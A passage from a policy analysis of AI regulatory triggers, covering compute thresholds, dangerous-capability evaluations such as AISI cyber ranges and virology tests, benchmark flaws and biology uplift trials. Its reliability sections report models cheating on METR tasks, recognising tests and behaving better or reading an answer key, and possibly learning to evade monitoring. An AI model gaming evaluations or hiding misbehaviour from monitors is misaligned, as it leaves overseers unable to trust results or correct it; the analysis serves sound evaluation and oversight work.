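Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the Canadian AI company Cohere, criticised compute thresholds in 2024 on several of these grounds. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore what happens after training. Cohere has made similar criticisms.

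Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. They want compute to determine which models regulators hear about and which developers must investigate their models' risks. They want the results of those investigations to determine the safeguards. They would accept precautions based on compute alone, but only if developers could drop them once they proved unnecessary.

Using training compute to decide which models to test works well when a large model turns out to be harmless, since its developer has lost only the cost of the tests. It works much less well when a small model is dangerous, because if nobody tests that model, no later stage of the process can correct the mistake.

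The made-up example of a testing duty shows how much this could matter. In it, 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous, the screen caught nine of them, and testing was worthwhile for any model with more than a 0.33% chance of being dangerous. If the link between compute and danger weakened so that the screen caught only five, with as many false alarms as before, five of the 896 unflagged models would be dangerous, or 0.56%. That is above 0.33%, so all the unflagged models would be worth testing too, and the screen would be pointless. With these figures, the screen has to catch about 70% of dangerous models to be useful.

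Nobody knows what share a real compute threshold would catch. Transformer argues that without one, developers would have to run thousands of expensive tests on models that foreseeably pose no risk, which would ruin many start-ups. The argument is strong while thorough tests are expensive, but cheap automated tests would weaken it. The EU's power to designate smaller models also helps, but the Commission must first learn that a particular model deserves attention.

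Some other measures are more closely related to risk than training compute is. Heim and Koessler mention capability tests, risk estimates and "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. They think all three are harder to measure, and that capability tests and risk estimates come too late to serve as a first filter.

They also see more efficient algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, and good test results for the models above it as a reason to raise it. Transformer would raise it whenever a new generation of models proved safe. This makes sense for a regulator trying to catch the first appearance of a dangerous ability, which will probably be in one of the largest models. But raising the threshold does little about the same ability appearing later in models trained with less compute, a problem Transformer says it is leaving aside.

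### Self-reported figures and incentives to stay below the line

All of these thresholds depend on developers reporting their own compute. Ansari's paper on hardware found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check the figures. Heim and Koessler still count outside verification among the advantages of compute, because a cloud provider could confirm how much a customer had used. Cloud providers keep records of usage for billing, but those records don't cover companies that train in their own data centres, and no single provider has the total when a customer splits its work among several. Chips that reliably counted their own operations would be better evidence. According to an estimate Ansari cites, they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

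Transformer argues that a company is very unlikely to hide a frontier training run, since it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government with a good chance of being caught. That seems right about secret training runs, but it is less reassuring about a developer just above the compute threshold that can choose among defensible estimates of its training compute.

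Developers can also legally stay below the compute threshold. Ansari lists four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a partly trained model, and using more compute when the model is run. Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to circumvent because using less of it generally produces a weaker model. These techniques recover some of the lost performance, so developers give up less by staying below the threshold.

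An unusual number of models just below the EU threshold would be one sign that developers were avoiding it, but Epoch's estimates are too rough to show such a cluster. Six models on its list are just above the threshold, between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, which is weak evidence that their developers were not trying hard to avoid it. Several of these models came out before the Act entered into force in August 2024, when their developers had less reason to avoid the threshold.

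### Spending, revenue and company-based scope

A legislature could set a threshold by training cost as well as by compute. Transformer notes that versions of SB 1047 covered models above a certain training cost, or with abilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. As chips get cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold gradually corresponds to more FLOP. This keeps small developers outside the rules, but a model with the same dangerous abilities can also drop below the threshold because training it has become cheaper.

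Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts and is a reasonable guide to whether the company can afford compliance. But it measures past sales, so a start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model while having almost no revenue. In California, that start-up would still have the lighter duties if its model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the state uses revenue only to decide which developers have the heavier duties. The number of users has a similar problem, since nobody can count them until the model is in use.

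Another option is for a rule to cover companies rather than individual models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine a developer's safety and security practices as a whole, because risk arises from the way digital systems, hardware and governance interact, and because a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. The paper is about what auditors should examine, but the argument also applies to who should fall under a rule. For example, a company's defences against theft matter whether it used 9 × 10^25 or 11 × 10^25 FLOP to train its latest model.

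Company-based scope would also largely solve the GPT-5 problem, because OpenAI would remain covered even if a particular model fell below the compute threshold. California's law partly takes this approach. A developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer, but its duties to publish information about each new frontier model still depend on that model's own training compute.

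A company-based rule would work less well for newcomers. A small firm that distils a dangerous capability into a cheap model could fall below any plausible spending or revenue threshold, and its model could fall below the compute threshold. A regulator would probably have to test the model itself to find the danger, and would need a reason other than these thresholds to choose it for testing.

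## Tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation can identify a dangerous model even if its developer used little compute to train it. But a test score is harder to interpret than a compute total because it depends on which tasks the evaluators chose, how hard they tried to make the model succeed, and whose performance they compared with the model's.

### How an evaluation works

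Evaluators start by describing the steps between someone's decision to cause damage and the damage itself. To take over a company's network, for example, an attacker has to get in, work out which machines are there, steal passwords and move from one machine to the next until they control the important ones.

The evaluators then look for the steps that stop most would-be attackers, since a model that helps only with the easy steps adds little danger. For biological weapons, one such step may be buying genetic material, because companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tests whether an AI agent can get past commercial screening software (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

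A good task resembles the hard step but is safe to run and easy to mark. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, so the marker only has to check whether it has the data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that these challenges test only isolated skills. A real attack can involve dozens of steps, and a model that can do each one might still lose track of the attack as a whole. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end.

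The next job is elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out the model's best performance. Evaluators also need results from people, because a score of 60% means little if nobody knows how hard the questions were. AISI sorts its shorter cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little security knowledge to more than ten years in the field, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

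Finally, someone has to decide whether the result reaches a capability threshold, the level of danger at which stronger safeguards are meant to apply. This usually takes judgement, because the result is a percentage and the threshold is defined by what the model could do in the world.

### What a failed test shows

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators did not bring the ability out, so test results can understate what it can do. AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, are an example. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

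Real attackers would not have to stop at 2.5 million tokens. A run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. In SecureBio's screening test, the versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's full safeguards refused every request. A version with no biological safeguards refused none and scored 69.8%. If SecureBio had tested only the protected versions, it would have learned that the safeguards worked on those requests, but almost nothing about what the model could do for someone who got around them.

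Test results also depend on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time. An attacker who could try 50 times with the same model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

A model's failure on a test is evidence that it cannot yet do something only if the evaluators removed its safeguards, gave it good tools, and allowed a large budget and many attempts. Even then, the model may soon gain the ability, because its developer can improve it or someone can build better tools for it.

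### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that researchers run into when working with viruses in a laboratory. The questions are difficult even for specialists, whose baseline score is 21.6%. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test. Because experts score so low, a model can beat nearly all of them and still get most of the questions wrong.

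By December 2026 the best models were well ahead of that baseline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 was also near the top. GPT-6.2 Astra did about equally well on a revised version of the test that is harder to answer by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its score. But it scored lower than earlier models on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge, and SecureBio did not see a distinct jump in its overall biological capabilities.

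These scores exclude questions that the model refused to answer. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 61% of the rest right, its reported score is 61%, but a user would get correct answers to only about 30% of all the questions. The reported score better reflects what the model knows, and so the danger if its safeguards fail, but it overstates the help an ordinary user can get today.

A high score suggests that a model could replace some of the advice an attacker would otherwise need from a specialist, but it does not show that the attacker could carry out that advice. AISI found that frontier models had far surpassed PhD-level experts, who scored 38%, on its biology questions. It warned, however, that knowledge alone falls far short of the laboratory support a trained researcher can give. Measuring how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory requires a trial with human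 subjects.

### The UK institute's cyber ranges

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network, so the range does not test whether the model could break in.

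In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts, some of the improvement could be luck.

The step count is useful to a regulator because it can change before any model completes the attack. On a pass-or-fail measure, Opus 4.6 would have looked no more dangerous than a model that could not get past the first step. However, the steps are not equally hard, so a model that completes 16 of the 32 is not necessarily halfway to a successful attack.

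AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

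Both ranges were easier than many real targets because they had no defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The range has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

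GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Zero Energy cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Because both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, Zero Energy in its current form can no longer show whether a later model is more dangerous than they are.

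AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable as far as elicitation goes, since better tools or a larger budget could have improved the results. But other parts of the set-up made the task easier. A mistake in a router's configuration let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. The models might therefore have done worse against the network that AISI meant to build.

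### From ability to likelihood

The ability these ranges measure causes harm only if someone wants to attack, gets around the model's safeguards, finds a way into a real network and avoids or outruns the people defending it. Zero Energy left out most of these conditions. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team.

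Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That judgement relied on the NCSC's knowledge of how poorly many real networks are secured, which no test of a model could have revealed.

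Tests of the strongest models also give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove many of its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The lag could change, and AISI says its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. But a regulator who sees a closed model pass a new test probably has months to prepare for open models that can do the same.

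### How developers turn results into levels

OpenAI sorts its models using its Preparedness Framework, a company policy first published in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could introduce unprecedented ones.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach Critical for cybersecurity, neither of which includes a pass mark on any test. The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

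OpenAI had to use judgement as the scores rose. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In August 2026, it said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. In September, it said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

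The August announcement set a lower bar for the evidence. A developer needs a convincing success in testing to show that a model has reached a capability level, but it can say that it "cannot rule out" the level if it lacks convincing evidence that the model falls short. Because such evidence is hard to produce, a rule that applies when a developer "cannot rule out" a level would take effect earlier and raise more false alarms.

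Outside tests show that the definition of Critical is open to interpretation. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges in one set of tests, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the Elite category. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical, although it left the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's later evaluation unsolved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). These results are consistent with the rating, since the definition requires success against many hardened systems, not all of them. Zero Energy is closer to the second way of reaching Critical, and AISI said its results supported OpenAI's rating, according to Enter.co's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*. A stricter reader could object that a network without a security team isn't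 hardened.

Anthropic's CB-1 level concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 level concerns help with novel ones. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between existing and new routes to harm. CB-2, the higher level, is probably harder to test for. Evaluators can check advice about a known virus against what virologists already know, but they have no such reference for a weapon that nobody has invented. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an indirect approach that OpenAI has tried. One of the company's exploratory tests measures whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for the kind of creativity that might lead to dangerous research.

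Each company writes its own definitions and decides whether its models have met them. SecureBio kept control of its methods when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and AISI builds its own ranges, but neither assigns OpenAI's levels. A law that relied on these levels would give each company a large say in when its own duties began. OpenAI has at least been willing to assign a level that has drawbacks for the company. It tightened GPT-6.2's cyber restrictions because of the test results, and acknowledged that this made the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

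### Harms without a capability test

Capability tests work best when a harm depends on a difficult task that a model either can or can't do. By contrast, the harms that critics attribute to social media, if they are real, built up over years as millions of teenagers did easy things, such as scrolling through photographs. An evaluator who tested Facebook for dangerous capabilities in 2006 would have found no difficult task to test.

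Developers' frameworks mostly leave out diffuse harms of this kind. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of its criteria, including that the risk must be measurable. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules on how its models should behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures may be sensible, but they do not give a regulator a capability threshold to use as a trigger.

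Evaluators could measure specific behaviours, such as how often a chatbot flatters its users or discourages them from ending a conversation. To treat the results as a sign of danger, they would have to show that these behaviours harm people over months or years. That would require the kind of long-term evidence that researchers have struggled to produce for social media.

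## How far capability test results can be trusted

A capability test can give a wrong result because the measurement is noisy, some of the questions are flawed, the test measures something other than the danger it is named for, or the company or model under test influences the outcome. Some of these problems trigger regulation too early, which burdens developers of safe models, and others trigger it too late.

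### Noise and scoring choices

In June, the nonprofit METR (2026), which tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In some tasks it exploited flaws in the test environment to get hidden information about the answer. METR therefore calculated the result in three ways.

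| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. That range is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

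More tasks and more attempts would narrow each range, but they would not settle how to count cheating. Counting it as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do honest engineering, but less sense if a regulator is worried about models that get around restrictions.

If a law set its trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the trigger on the usual method and above it on the other two. Noise can also move a result across the trigger in either direction. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

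The wording of the law affects whether noise in test scores is more likely to cause a false alarm or to delay the trigger. Suppose a safe model has a 10% chance of scoring above the trigger by luck on each test. If any such score counts, five independent tests give a 41% chance of a false alarm. If the developer can choose which of the five scores to report, a delay is more likely.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That was a sensible way to handle an unreliable measurement, but a law that depended on a single number would not allow it.

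### Broken questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these were flawed, mostly because the tests required something the description left out, such as a particular function name.

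That comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem but could not guess the missing details would therefore have scored at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Other faults raised scores. The problems and their solutions were public, and every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

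OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its advice. AI agents working under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes a separate audit of the whole set, reports that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. That figure covers only faults that make good answers fail, so it is broadly consistent with OpenAI's results.

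Some of the broken tasks must have been too easy to pass. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 passes, but by the lower count of broken tasks only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers thought lax tests, which accept incomplete work, were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

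If a test is too strict, a capable model gets a low score and the regulatory trigger takes effect too late. Lax tests and leaked answers inflate scores, so the trigger takes effect too early. When a benchmark has both kinds of fault, regulators can't tell from the score alone which has the larger effect.

Neither benchmark tests directly for a dangerous capability, but OpenAI says such results inform its safety decisions. A law that named SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have depended on a discredited measure by early 2026. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change both a threshold's value and the metric it uses.

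### Tests that measure something else

A test with no broken questions can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Most of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

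Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on the exam therefore does not predict how it would handle larger numbers.

The review is probably better evidence about researchers' habits than about the tests regulators rely on. It stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, which probably include many dangerous capability evaluations. AISI's cyber ranges, for instance, are more realistic than most of the benchmarks in the review.

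If a test doesn't accurately measure the capability it is meant to measure (weak construct validity), a regulatory trigger based on it can take effect too early or too late. The Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge but not laboratory skill, so a trigger based on it alone would probably take effect too early. A trigger based on a cyber test that covers only known kinds of attack could take effect too late for a model that invented new ones. Formatting rules can also delay a trigger, because a capable model may lose marks for a correct answer in the wrong format.

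### Influence by developers and models

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. According to METR, both sides understood that the review was meant to check for confidential information, and it did not lead METR to change any conclusion. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

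Other evaluators work under tighter limits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and information. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. A company that wants to avoid new duties benefits from weak testing, so its influence will usually make a trigger take effect too late. A trigger could take effect too early if a company exaggerated a model's abilities to impress customers.

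Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run. The early version explicitly mentioned being tested in 2.0% of samples, and the late version did so in 20.6%. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, and apparently nobody intended the increase.

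A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best.

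Models can spot a test when asked, which is different from noticing one unprompted or behaving differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of test recognition in open models barely agree, so a single score for "evaluation awareness" is itself a contested proxy.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o3 took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being in a test. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, or deliberately underperforms in them, a trigger based on its test results will take effect too late. Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-research benchmark and used its answer key.

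If a model recognises that it is being tested, this arguably weakens some conclusions more than others. A model that completes a difficult attack in a test can do so under those conditions, whether or not it knew about the test. A finding that bad behaviour stays below a limit is less secure. In a made-up example, a model schemes, or covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, in 5% of tests, and the limit is 10%. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

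### How well the remedies work

Outside evaluators mainly reduce the developer's influence over testing. How much they help depends on their access. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, from using the model with minimal information to inspecting its internals with comprehensive information. They note that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits and say that current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A developer can also refuse an audit unless a law requires one.

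Publishing the test conditions lets readers see how much a result depends on them. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate, outsiders could not have known that treating cheating differently gave a figure about 24 times as high. But publishing the questions can leak the answers into later models' training data. Evaluators can publish the budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rules while keeping some questions private. Outsiders then cannot check the private questions for faults, so an independent reviewer has to check them in confidence.

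A safety margin means setting the trigger below the dangerous level. Google's framework, for example, includes early warning tests with their own alert thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers strengthened safeguards after a model set off an early warning or they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

Measurement noise gives a rough idea of how large the margin should be. On METR's usual scoring, an estimate of 11.3 hours was compatible with a true value of 40. A regulator who wanted to act before models reached 40 hours would therefore need a trigger at about 11 hours. When cheating attempts were discarded, the top of the uncertainty range was 160 times the estimate, which no practical margin could cover. A wider margin also causes more false alarms, so it is better suited to triggering a testing requirement than a ban.

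Repeated testing after release can correct a result that was too low or has gone out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their models and the surrounding software. They want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, and new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Retesting will sometimes come too late, particularly for open-weight models.

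Monitoring real use can also help when models recognise tests, because it doesn't depend on a staged test. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving inside the company. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks nobody could check whether this had happened without deep access to the company's internal systems.

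### Whether rerunning tests can settle disputes

Disputes over test results could come to resemble the one over social media. A developer who disliked a result could find experts to challenge the scoring, much as Haidt and Rausch challenged how Ferguson pooled experiments. Both sides would find plenty to dispute in METR's three estimates.

However, an evaluator can give the same model the same task hundreds of times, change one condition and measure the difference. AISI did something similar with GPT-5.5's token limit. Social media researchers can't observe the same teenagers growing up both with and without Instagram. Researchers can also recheck a test's questions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation in the same year, whereas researchers are still arguing about survey data that Orben and Przybylski analysed in 2019.

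Rerunning a test removes only the errors that vary from one run to the next. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score, however many runs go into it, cannot show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use. To find out, an evaluator has to present the same task in both settings and compare the results. Some tasks exist only as tests, so they cannot be compared this way. The evaluator also needs continued access to the model, which a developer can withdraw unless the model is open-weight.

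Despite these limits, regulators are better placed to settle what a model can do than they were to settle what Instagram had done to teenagers. Rerunning a test is much less useful for deciding how much harm a given score implies. To find out whether models that pass AISI's cyber ranges lead to more real attacks, researchers would have to study those attacks, which have many causes, and companies hold much of the data. To act without waiting for the answer, a legislature must accept the ability itself as enough reason for the duty.

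## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Researchers can't easily trace real attacks back to a model's abilities, but they can measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the model than without it. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to attempt a difficult task with or without an AI system, then compare how many succeed.

### Marginal risk as a measurement

Random assignment makes the groups with and without AI similar on average, so if the group with AI does much better, the AI is probably the reason. If the group without AI can use everything an attacker already has, such as search engines and online videos, the difference estimates marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to those existing tools. Researchers can still create a comparison group by blocking AI tools during the trial, whereas social media researchers had almost nobody left to compare users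 with.

A trial's estimate of how much AI helps depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Suppose five models come out in turn. The first makes people 1.2 times as likely to succeed as they would be with no AI, and each later model makes them 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the one before. Trials that compared each model with its predecessor would find only small effects, yet people using the fifth model would succeed about 2.5 times as often as people with no AI. Comparison with the previous model is the right test for deciding whether to release a new one, because the older model would remain available if the release were blocked. Comparison with no AI is more useful for a law covering frontier AI as a whole.

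### The laboratory trial of 2025

According to METR, an AI model could outscore most expert virologists on a written test by early 2025, but nobody knew whether a novice could use one to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. METR employs one of the trial's senior authors.

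The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks. Three of these formed the core sequence, which modelled building a virus from its genetic code but used harmless materials. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

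Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results leaned in AI's favour. On a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

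Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. Still, their estimate is a better guess than no effect, since they calculated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least slightly.

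### What the trial could detect

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than they had expected, and almost everyone failed.

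If AI had doubled the 6.6% success rate, about ten people in a group of 76 would have succeeded instead of five. Luck can easily hide a difference of five people. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group for 80% power:

people per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives about 320 people.

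| True effect of AI on a 6.6% success rate | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | about 1,600 |
| 2 times | about 320 |
| 3 times | about 100 |
| 5 times | about 30 |

The formula assumes a two-sided test, which checks whether AI hinders people as well as whether it helps them. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only whether it helps. That test would still need about 250 people per group to detect a doubling, more than three times as many as they had. They calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a rise to 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting one to 17%. So the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect on the core sequence, but poor evidence against a doubling.

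### The developers' own trials

Earlier biology studies were smaller still. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots gave relevant information, though it produced no controlled estimate of uplift. In 2024, a randomised study of 15 red teams, which played attackers, found no significant benefit from using a language model as well as the web. Anthropic also found no significant benefit that year in a trial with 30 experts.

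The results changed in 2025. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The uplift was 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The Future of Life Institute listed no uplift trials by the six other developers it reviewed.

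Anthropic ran two more biology trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In one, people wrote virology protocols and graders counted the critical failures. The average was 4.3 with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's report. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. This may be chance, but it is a reason not to conclude much from small differences between models.

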